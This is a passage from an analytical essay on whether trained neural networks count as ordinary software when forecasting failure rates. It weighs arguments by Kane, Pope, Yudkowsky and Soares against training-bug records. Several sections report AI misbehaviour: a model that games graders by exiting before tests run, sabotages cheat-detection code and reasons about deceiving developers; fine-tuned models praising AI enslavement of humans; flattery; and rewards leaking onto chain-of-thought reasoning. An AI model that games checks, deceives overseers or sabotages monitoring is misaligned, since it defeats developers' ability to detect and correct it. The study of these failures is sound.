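| Mistakes in the code cause vulnerabilities | The mistake is somewhere in perhaps 50 megabytes of code | The cause is usually the combined effect of much of the training data, which runs to thousands of gigabytes |
| Careful analysis finds the mistake | Engineers can follow the steps that led to the failure | Developers can only guess which data caused it |
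| A bug stays fixed | Removing the mistake removes the bug | After retraining, developers know only that the behaviour is gone for the prompts they tried |
| The same code does the same thing each time | The same input gives the same output | Adding a question mark to a prompt may change the answer |
| A team can build to a specification | Programmers can write code for a stated purpose | Developers cannot guarantee a general rule, such as never advising a crime |

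Kane illustrates the scale with FineWeb, a public dataset of about 11.25 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 85,000 years to finish it.

The list makes ordinary software look a little better than it is, as Kane partly admits. He notes that his claims don't hold for programs that run on many machines or do several things at once. In such programs, a bug may appear only when two operations finish in an unlucky order, and engineers can spend weeks failing to reproduce it. One critic of Manheim's essay also cited corrupted data and cosmic rays that flip a bit in a computer's memory. The same critic pointed out that developers can write repeatable tests for a model by fixing its random seed, the number that determines its random choices.

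Kane also understates what developers can specify. He describes the best AI companies as having basically one lever, which makes a model "better". But the billing company can state a refund limit, train the assistant on examples that respect it, and get an assistant that nearly always does. The company can't get a guarantee, but ordinary software seldom comes with one either, because proofs like seL4's take so much work.

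Kane's point about tracing causes is stronger. An engineer can trace a wrong late fee to one line of code, but an engineer investigating overgenerous refunds may find a suspicious set of training conversations, retrain without them, see an improvement, and still not know whether they were the cause. This is a good reason to doubt that software's record of repair applies to trained networks. But none of the five beliefs is about how often a system ends up with an unintended goal, so a manager who accepts Kane's whole list has reason to distrust the 3 percent figure but still doesn't know whether the right figure is higher or lower.

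### Chess engines and old code

One commenter objected that, if Manheim's title is right, the chess engine Stockfish is software but DeepMind's AlphaZero is not. Programmers wrote the rules that older versions of Stockfish used to judge a position, such as how much a bishop is worth. AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. The two look alike to someone who only wants a good move.

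Another commenter noted that the example was out of date. Stockfish has included a neural network since version 12, and its developers have since removed the handwritten evaluation. It would be odd to say that an update stopped Stockfish from being software. In both engines, people wrote the search that looks ahead through possible moves, and training produced the evaluation of the positions it reaches. A forecaster can ask which part is likely to cause the outcome in question without deciding how to classify the whole engine.

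The user's view is good enough for predicting how often an engine will crash or win an ordinary game, but it is much less useful for unusual positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go engine stronger than any human player. The program won more than 97 percent of its games, mostly by exploiting KataGo's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones, a weakness that was barely evident in KataGo's ordinary games.

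Handwritten engines had blind spots too, so the KataGo result doesn't show that learned engines fail more often. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat the chess engine Rybka over 271 moves by blocking the position and waiting for it to make a mistake. Rybka's programmer could look for the rule responsible, but KataGo's learned evaluation contained no written rule to find. The KataGo result does show that two systems can look the same to a user across thousands of games and still differ in ways that appear only when someone searches for them.

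A commenter on *AI is not software* proposed that the weights are data, as a photograph is data and the photo editor is software. On this view, AI is still software, even though some common expectations about software fail for it. Manheim replied in a related discussion that he had not meant his title as a definition. He was objecting to the "hidden inference" people make when they hear "software" and assume that AI meets all those expectations. That leaves little dispute about the name, and people can check the expectations one at a time.

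A harder objection is that nobody fully understands large programs either. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has about 40 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than five working years. Engineers divide the work, so the person who maintains the code for one network card doesn't need to understand the file system, and can usually find out why a given line exists. Kane anticipates this objection and denies that people could divide up a model in the same way. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so there is no obvious way to divide them among engineers.

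Some old code is harder to explain than the Linux example suggests. A bank may depend on a program whose authors retired decades ago and whose behaviour nobody there can explain. Its staff may leave a strange line alone because something might rely on it. By contrast, a reviewer can read a program that a language model wrote on request, compare it with a specification and correct a wrong instruction, even though no person wrote it.

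The records of code review and repair seem more likely to carry over to the program the language model wrote, because they depend mainly on whether someone can read the instructions and trace a failure to them. This favours Ruby's version of the premise, about explaining the parts, over the version about who wrote them. It also makes exclusion from the class a matter of degree, because researchers who learn to explain more of a network bring it closer to engineered software in that respect, though explaining one addition is only a small step.

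### What Brooks meant by growing software

In 1986, Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, told programmers to grow software. If ordinary software is also grown, being grown might not seem to distinguish trained networks from it.

Brooks gave this advice in the essay *No Silver Bullet*. He argued that the hardest part of making software is "deciding precisely what to build", as *After forty years still no silver bullet* (2026) recounts. He thought syntax errors were trivial compared with the conceptual errors in most systems, so better programming tools would help less than people hoped.

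For programs too complicated to design fully in advance, Brooks recommended a method he credited to the computer scientist Harlan Mills. Programmers first get a skeleton running, with empty placeholders for the working parts. They then fill in the placeholders a few at a time, so that the program always runs. For the older billing program, the skeleton might accept a bill, call an empty fee routine and print the bill unchanged. A programmer would later add the rule about thirty days.

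Brooks took the image of growth from living things, and his example of something "grown, not built" was the brain. But a programmer who follows his advice still writes every addition for a reason. Brooks uses "grown" to describe the order of the work, while Olah, Yudkowsky and Soares use it to describe how a system's contents come about, so a program that is grown in Brooks's sense can still be handcrafted in theirs.

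Brooks's reason for the advice weakens a different part of the argument for exclusion. If much of the trouble with software comes from people not knowing precisely what they want, it can arise no matter who or what produces the instructions. Somebody at the billing company still has to decide what the graders should reward, and may decide wrongly. So the record of wrong requirements may apply to training even if the records of coding mistakes and repairs do not.

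### Two forecasts from outside the class

If the manager accepts the argument and crosses out the 3 percent, the argument gives no basis for choosing another number. Excluding a case from a class only removes the support for the forecast based on that class. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked people who expected neural networks to be intelligent because brains are, and wrote that no law requires two things that share one property to share any other. Similarly, two things that came about in different ways need not differ in other respects.

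Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap by arguing that training selects for behaviour, that many different goals would produce the same behaviour, and that developers can neither choose among those goals directly nor see which one training produced. They think very few of those goals would leave people alive if a superintelligence pursued them.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) responds to a podcast interview Yudkowsky gave that year. Pope put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent. He regards machine learning as its own category, so he rejects comparisons with computer security and rocketry. He also does not want to return networks to the class of engineered products.

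His evidence is that networks tolerate treatment that would wreck most machines. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer, the usual design for language models, with little loss of performance. A computer whose owner swapped its hard drive with its processor would not start. Researchers can also do arithmetic on what a model has learned. They train it further on some task A and subtract the old weights from the new ones, which gives a "task vector":

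τ_A = θ_A − θ_base

If they do the same for task B, they can add both vectors to the original weights and get a model that is good at both tasks:

θ_new = θ_base + τ_A + τ_B

Subtracting a vector makes the model worse at that task. Pope adds that larger models learn faster and are more robust, and that developers can often double a model's size without adjusting anything else, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tanks this way would cause an explosion.

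He also cites a debate in which Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, could not have worked at the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within 24 hours. One reply was that these networks are still finicky, and that others were rumoured to have tried similar ideas without success. Researchers rarely publish such failures, so one famous success is weak evidence of how often first attempts work.

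A larger problem is that these examples concern performance. A model with two layers swapped still predicts text fairly well, but nobody checked whether its behaviour still tends towards the same outcomes in unfamiliar situations. The tolerance may even hide mistakes. A mistake in rocket design tends to become obvious, whereas an engineer who makes one in a training pipeline may still get a capable model and not notice.

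Pope's objection to the security comparison is about adversaries. A defence that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. If a training method gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, gradient descent will not change its tendencies to defeat the method. (Developers who relied on it for a hundred independent training runs would still have only a 37 percent chance of no failures, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Pope suggests training several models and having them check one another, which helps to the extent that they do not all fail in the same way.)

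One commenter answered that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, but said that the laws governing training do not. The commenter accepted the point about training. The two mainly disagreed about how often an ordinary choice of loss and data would produce an adversary, and neither had a count.

In 2023 Pope could also point out that the pressure on chatbots to fail came from users. ChatGPT behaved well in most conversations and failed when someone wrote a clever prompt, but it did not steer ordinary conversations towards failure. That observation applies to fewer cases now that models act on their own for long periods. No user tricked OpenAI's agents into attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. However, the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety controls off, so the case is a poor guide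 to how they behave in normal use.

Pope also argues that training is likely to produce only a narrow range of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reason from the many goals that would be consistent with the trained behaviour. Pope thinks this is misleading because developers use a few similar learning methods and largely the same human text, so their systems will cover only a small part of the range of possible systems. He argues that developers can instil a tendency roughly in proportion to the number of examples of it they have. They have plenty of examples of people acting decently and of assistants being helpful.

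Several readers disputed this. One replied that good examples cover only the situations in the training data, and a capable system may later discover a harmful action that nobody thought to include. Another doubted that human values would be good enough even if a network copied them perfectly, because people often treat weaker groups badly.

A third reader objected that pessimists worry that a system's concepts will change as its picture of the world changes, so that an aim it learned under the old concepts comes to mean something else. The reader said this worry does not come from "the reference class" of chatbots writing rude sentences. Pope answered that, besides removing rudeness, training on human feedback had already made models better at following instructions and less prone to invent facts. He thought suitable training data could probably solve the problem of changing concepts.

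Both sides can accept that trained networks are "grown, not built" without changing their forecasts. They disagree about how learned goals extend to new situations, and knowing how a network was produced does not resolve that disagreement.

### Probes, reactors and "all the more so"

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as grown in chapter 2 of their book. In chapter 10 they compare the problem of controlling it with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, all of which engineers built from parts they could explain. If trained networks are too unlike engineered things for the hundred billing programs to count, it is unclear why a lost space probe should count.

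One answer is that the comparisons concern the circumstances of failure. Engineers cannot reach a probe after launch to repair it. In computer security, an attacker looks for the one input that breaks the system. In a reactor, the danger is how fast power can rise. If each generation of neutrons causes k times as many in the next, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from splitting uranium-235 arrive seconds late on average, which keeps the growth slow enough to control as long as k stays below roughly 1.0065. Above that level, power can multiply many times within a second.

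Such circumstances would trouble people who grow a system as much as people who build one. On this reading the book is consistent, because it classes AI by the situation its makers face. But critics can then ask whether AI's makers do face that situation. Hanson denies that their chance to make repairs is so limited, and Pope denies that they face a comparable adversary.

The comparisons also invite an "all the more so" argument:

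1. Engineers understood probes, reactors and secure programs well, and many of these failed anyway.
2. Developers understand trained networks much less well.
3. Less understanding means more failure, whatever the method of making.
4. So trained networks will fail at least as often.

In this argument, "grown" only explains why networks are poorly understood. The argument also justifies treating good and bad records differently, which might otherwise look like cheating. If networks fail at least as often as machines we understand, the machines' failure rate is a lower limit on the networks' rate. A high failure rate among the machines would then imply a high rate among networks, but a low one wouldn't show that networks are reliable.

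How useful the lower limit is depends on which machines the forecaster starts from. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed, so starting from them gives a lower limit of 50 percent. Starting from the billing company's programs gives a lower limit of 3 percent, which Hanson could accept without changing his mind. The argument still depends on the choice of a reference class, because someone has to argue that powerful AI is more like a Mars mission than a billing program.

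The premise that less understanding means more failure is also doubtful as a general rule. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. By then doctors had used it with fairly predictable results for seventy years, because they had seen its effects in a great many patients. Long experience can make up for a lack of understanding when individual failures are bearable. The premise is much more plausible when it compares only cases with equally little chance to learn from failures. The argument then depends on the claim that makers of a very powerful AI get only one critical try.

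The phrase "whatever the method of making" raises another problem. Yudkowsky said in the interview that someone building a first rocket will be wrong about something, and that it would be surprising if the error made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky was in the position of an outside critic who says the rocket will fail, and that the rocket is more likely to work if such a critic is wrong about rockets. A commenter defended the original remark as meaning that engineers rarely solve a technical problem by accident, which is true of rockets because they leave little room for error.

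The point can be put in a formula. Let E be how far the result departs from what its makers intended, and T the largest departure that does no serious harm. Then

chance of failure = P(E > T)

Less understanding usually makes E larger. Grown systems could still fail less often than rockets if their T is also larger, so the argument works only if T does not grow enough to compensate. For a learned goal, T is how far the goal can stray from the intended one before pursuing it does great harm. Pope thinks T is fairly large, and points out that anyone would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, yet most people try to avoid such situations. Yudkowsky and Soares think T is almost zero once a system is much more capable than the people who trained it.

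## The view that the training code is software and the trained network is its product

Many engineers who work with neural networks would tell the manager in the billing example that the pipeline that trained the assistant is software, so the record of the company's hundred earlier programs helps estimate how many mistakes the pipeline contains. They would treat the assistant's goal as a separate question, because it comes from the weights, which the pipeline produced. On this view, programmer error affects the goal only to the extent that it changes what the network learns.

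Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, wrote that even if the code that builds a network is free of bugs, the network may behave unexpectedly because of a badly chosen setting or unrepresentative training examples. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 141 studies and made a similar distinction. A learning algorithm searches a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well, so people write the search procedure but not the program it finds.

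One objection is that nobody writes a compiler's output either, yet everyone counts it as software. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and it has to preserve the meaning of that code. If the late fee is wrong in the machine instructions, either it was wrong in the source code or the compiler has a bug, and an engineer can find out which. But the billing company's training code contains no statement about refunds for the weights to preserve.

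The division also affects testing. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, complain that most methods for testing networks assume the training program was sound. Neither a wrong answer nor a good score from the network proves whether it was, because every model makes some errors and nobody knows what score a faultless program would have produced. The company has to check its pipeline directly, and even if the pipeline passes, the company still won't know what the assistant's goal is.

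### How much a code fault can matter

Let f be the chance that the pipeline contains a code fault that corrupts the goal, and g the chance that the network ends up with a wrong goal when there is no such fault. Then

P(wrong goal) = f + (1 − f)·g

The goal is wrong by definition if a corrupting fault is present, and wrong with probability g otherwise. This is an identity, so it holds for any values of f and g. The invented figures below show what the company would gain by halving f.

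| Chance of a wrong goal from faultless code (g) | Total when f is 2% | Total when f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 60.8% | 60.4% |

The same improvement in code review removes a third of the risk if g is 1 percent but makes almost no difference if g is 60 percent. The right-hand side of the identity can also be written g + f(1 − g), so perfect code (f = 0) would lower the total only to g.

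Software's record is evidence about f, but forecasters disagree mostly about g. Pope and Yudkowsky could accept the same estimate of f and still disagree as much as before.

Even f is only partly a question about software. Suppose N faults remain in the pipeline, and each has an independent chance c of corrupting the goal. Then

f = 1 − (1 − c)^N

With 20 faults and a chance of 0.1 percent each (again invented figures), f is about 2 percent. A company that knows its own record can estimate N fairly well. But c depends on how training responds to a mistake, and we can't measure that by counting faults in ordinary programs.

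### Faults that lower performance or pass unnoticed

Code in deep-learning projects often fails in the same ways as other software. When Humbatova and colleagues sampled 100 bug reports and fixes from such projects, 97 concerned generic programming bugs. They then read 1,059 fixes, reports and forum questions and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They collected 375 faults specific to deep learning, 226 of them from the interviews. Public records mostly cover problems in code, so counting only those records misses many mistakes in how people set up training.

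Some of these faults stop a program or raise an error, while others produce wrong results without doing either. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) calls the first kind crash bugs and the second silent bugs. Estimates of how common silent bugs are depend on what people count. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) found 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 reported issues (about 7 percent) with TensorFlow, a widely used library. Another study examined 1,000 bugs that developers had fixed in four such libraries and found that 24.3 percent gave incorrect results without a crash.

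The most detailed recent count comes from Amazon. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the training of five newly released language models in three frameworks (packages of ready-made training code). They found 61 problems across 13 combinations of model and framework, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the team's check for stable training.

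In one case, the code that loaded the weights of the open model gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of 32 tables of numbers. The tables were square, so they still fit. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, yet the loss fell as usual and the run passed the stability check. In another case, the computer stored weights with so few digits that it rounded small changes away. Of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed, 92 percent did not change, yet the loss looked normal.

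Faults like these waste training or damage the model, but they give little reason to expect a competent system with a different aim. A third fault, in the code for GLM-5.3-Flash, comes closer to changing a tendency. The code left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was never trained to stop. Even so, anyone who used the model would presumably notice the problem soon.

Wen and colleagues caught most of the silent faults with familiar testing methods, comparing each stage of training with a trusted reference, such as the official model files or an independent calculation of the same quantity. They found the swapped tables just by reading the loading code. So the split view is right that software engineering works on the pipeline, where most stages have one correct output. The team did not measure what the trained models aimed at, and had no reference for that, so its count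 is strong evidence about N but almost none about c. Most such evidence also comes from public code. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) warns that the largest training runs often use private frameworks, whose faults outsiders cannot count.

Training can also absorb a good deal of error in the verdicts it learns from. Suppose a fault in the billing pipeline swaps "good" and "bad" for a random share ε of the graders' verdicts. If a correct verdict pushes the weights by an amount d, the average push becomes

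(1 − ε)·d + ε·(−d) = (1 − 2ε)·d

With a quarter of the verdicts swapped, the push is half as strong but still in the right direction. It disappears when half are swapped and reverses when more than half are. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls swapped verdicts "ubiquitous" in human feedback.

*RLTHF* (2025) suggests how much wrong verdicts weaken a trained model. The researchers took two public sets of human comparisons and reversed the verdicts that conflicted with a scoring model's scores, which were 25 percent of one set and 20 percent of the other. Models trained on the revised sets beat a baseline 55.7 and 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 and 59.4 percent for models trained on the original sets. If the reversals were right, about a fifth to a quarter of the original verdicts were wrong, and the models trained on them were weaker but still slightly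 better than the baseline.

The formula assumes that the swaps are random. If the fault affects only customers who sound unsure of their claims, ε is 1 for those customers and 0 for everyone else. The average over all conversations would look normal, even though the assistant learned the opposite of the intended behaviour towards those customers.

### A reversed reward

OpenAI once reversed the whole signal by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a cheerful tone. People compared its continuations, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and training rewarded GPT-2 according to that prediction. A penalty kept the text close to ordinary language. For an opening x and a continuation y, the total reward was

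R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the predicted human rating, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives it. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers say this would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so that training in effect maximised

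−r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The model still wrote fluent English, but training now pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this after the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, so that a labeller could have stopped the training.

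This is a clear exception to the rule that random mistakes make a program worse at its task. Every update depends on the sign of the reward, so one small error redirected everything the model learned. The case shows that f is above zero. But a fault this thorough is easy to notice from a few outputs, so a billing company that reversed its reward would find out in the first hour of testing.

The same project also produced an unintended tendency that was not caused by a fault in the code. The researchers used 60,000 human comparisons to train other versions of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 percent of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98 percent in their news summaries. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but nobody told them to penalise copying, and a copied sentence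 is usually accurate.

Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. But the researchers thought the human summaries were better. They suspected that labellers who wanted to work fast had just checked whether a summary copied its source. The reversed sign lasted one night, but quality control missed the copying, which ended up in the published results.

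Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a simpler example that involves no human graders. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The reward was correct and the code worked, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

Someone can always call leaving the coin in one place a mistake afterwards, but counting every wrong goal as evidence of a fault in the pipeline makes g zero by definition and moves the whole risk into f. This would not help a forecaster, because software's record covers departures from a specification that people wrote before testing. No such specification required the developers to move the coin or the labellers to penalise copying, so a reviewer could have approved every line of both pipelines without predicting what the models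 would learn.

### Errors that developers reported in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-2 case is old, and large developers have more checks now. They still make mistakes in training runs, and they describe some of them in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that they often obeyed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). When told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities. Anthropic then discovered that it had left out the only set of fine-tuning examples containing harmful system prompts.

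Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the examples largely solved the problem. But Anthropic wrote in the card, as quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, that it did not think the omission was the only cause and that it had needed several kinds of changes to its training methods. If so, a clerical error explains part of the behaviour, and the rest is due to g.

Other errors concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it poorer evidence of what the model is doing. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had kept to its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

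The practice failed in later models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had gone unnoticed in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

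Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that someone who looked at 100 random samples would probably have found the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1 percent chance of finding the smaller error. The check also works only if the person looking knows that exposed reasoning is a fault, and Redwood suspected that nobody had clear responsibility for this.

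These errors did not necessarily give any model a wrong goal. Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. The errors may do more to hinder repair, since a developer who cannot trust the chain of thought has one fewer way to notice a wrong goal that arose for some other reason. Redwood nevertheless puts the incidents in a reference class of errors that could be fatal with more powerful models. That is a reasonable use of an engineering record, because the record predicts how reliably a company carries out its plans.

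### One faulty grader, two different outcomes

An experiment at Anthropic shows that a fault can reveal little about the goal that results from it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published the experiment in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the automatic graders had exploitable faults. In one such cheat, the submitted program exits with a success signal before the tests have run, and the grader records a pass.

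The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with users with malicious aims and produced reasoning about deceiving its developers. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 percent of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

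They then repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The graders had the same faults, and the model still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers' explanation is that cheating is associated with other kinds of wrongdoing in human writing, so training a model to cheat also strengthens the rest, and that permission to cheat weakens this association.

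A code reviewer would have found the same fault in both pipelines. A sentence or two of English in the training prompt determined whether that fault corrupted the model's behaviour beyond programming. In the terms used earlier, c changed a great deal while N stayed the same. Software's record provides no estimate of c, because ordinary programs do not generalise from a fault in their tests.

The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists in realistic training and that developers can weaken it with little effort once they know about it. It does not estimate how often the mechanism arises, because the researchers picked tasks they knew to be exploitable and made sure the model knew how to exploit them.

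### Faults in the data

In other cases the training code works perfectly but the training examples are bad. The best-known case is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised the enslavement of humans by AI and gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model did not give them.

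In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user said it was for teaching a security class. Training on those examples did not produce the wider misconduct. As with the exploitable graders, the model learned the same narrow behaviour both times, but the surrounding text changed what else it learned.

Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, have the same weakness. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, with the harmful answer marked as better. Afterwards the model preferred harmful answers in seven other domains too. The reversal was more complete than when they used the same data on the language model the reward model was built from.

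They found that the network changed in two steps. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind brought its representations of sound and harmful answers closer together. Only harmful data then moved the representations of harmful answers to the side that earns a high score. A developer who trained an assistant with this reward model would be using a reversed reward much like the one in 2019, although no line of code would have the wrong sign.

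Data can also do this without anyone meaning harm. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes an early version of the model that sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research on deception. The likely cause was that published transcripts of that research had ended up in the training data.

By the definition used here, bad data is not a code fault, so these cases belong to g. Part of g is still human error, though. Let d be the chance that a mistake in the data or in the choice of reward corrupts the goal, and h the chance of a wrong goal when the developers have made no such mistake. Then

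g = d + (1 − d)·h

If d is 20 percent and h is 50 percent (also invented numbers), g is 60 percent. The record of wrong requirements in ordinary software may help estimate d, because both involve people asking for the wrong thing, but not h, which covers cases like the coin. Even if a company removed every mistake from its data, h would still be 50 percent.

### Tracing a habit to its cause

Engineers can usually trace a fault in the pipeline. Wen and colleagues traced 50 of their 61 problems to the code responsible. In one case, training on eight machines ran out of memory. A test on a single machine reproduced the error in about three minutes, and engineers then found the operation responsible in the code. Tracing something the network has learned takes longer, as OpenAI found when its models began mentioning goblins unusually often.

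OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. A check of its verbal habits in November 2025 showed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often than before, and "gremlin" 52 percent more. This seemed harmless, but the habit became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

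The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered at the time. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language but did not mention goblins.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or a gremlin. The code computed the reward as intended, but the reward people had chosen to encourage playfulness happened to favour this form of it.

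This did not explain why goblins also turned up in other conversations. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's answers later became examples for further training, so each round could strengthen the habit. Anyone who read the code would have concluded that the reward affected only the Nerdy personality.

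A more serious habit also came from a mistake in what people chose to reward. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training from human feedback, summarises OpenAI's account. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this overpowered the other rewards. The new model did well on standard tests, and trial users preferred it. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery.

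Both habits are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can trace a network's behaviour to its causes. OpenAI found the reward responsible for the goblin references, removed it, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool. The engineers also had the unusual advantage of being able to search for a word. The billing assistant that talks customers out of valid claims would use no particular word to do it, so its company would have to suspect the tendency before it could start counting cases.

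## What passing tests shows about a learned goal

A company usually has to write its tests before it knows what will go wrong, and then decide what a clean result is worth. For ordinary programs, statistics gives a fairly exact answer. Suppose the billing company draws n bills at random from the kind its older program handles in use, and the program gets every one right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

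p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A program that failed more often than this would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, so testers conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower. After 10,000 passes the bound is 0.03 percent. That is good enough for a company with a few thousand bills a month. A service that people use a billion times could still fail 300,000 times.

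This calculation applies whether or not anyone wrote the system's behaviour. If the billing assistant handles 10,000 randomly drawn complaints without a mistake, the same bound applies to it. To this extent, people who class trained networks with software are right about testing.

### How far a clean record goes

The bound shrinks slowly, which matters when a single failure would do great harm. Rules for airliners require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to check this kind of requirement by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14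 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

The method remains impractical even if engineers repair faults during the test. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over a handful of repairs. By their estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the airliner standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

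Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why progress slows. Common faults show up early and engineers remove them, so the faults that remain are rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The two researchers also derived a simple rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

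t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of surviving another 9,000. Greater confidence requires other evidence, usually the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that using that record requires some measure of how similar two programs are, and that nobody had one. They were comparing ordinary programs with each other, so the problem of choosing a reference class arises even without neural networks.

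Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They denied having set a fixed limit to what tests can establish, and noted that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether its answers are judged correctly. This describes the testing of language models fairly well. The billing company could run a million simulated complaints over a weekend and lower its bound on the failure rate to three in a million, but the bound would apply to simulated customers.

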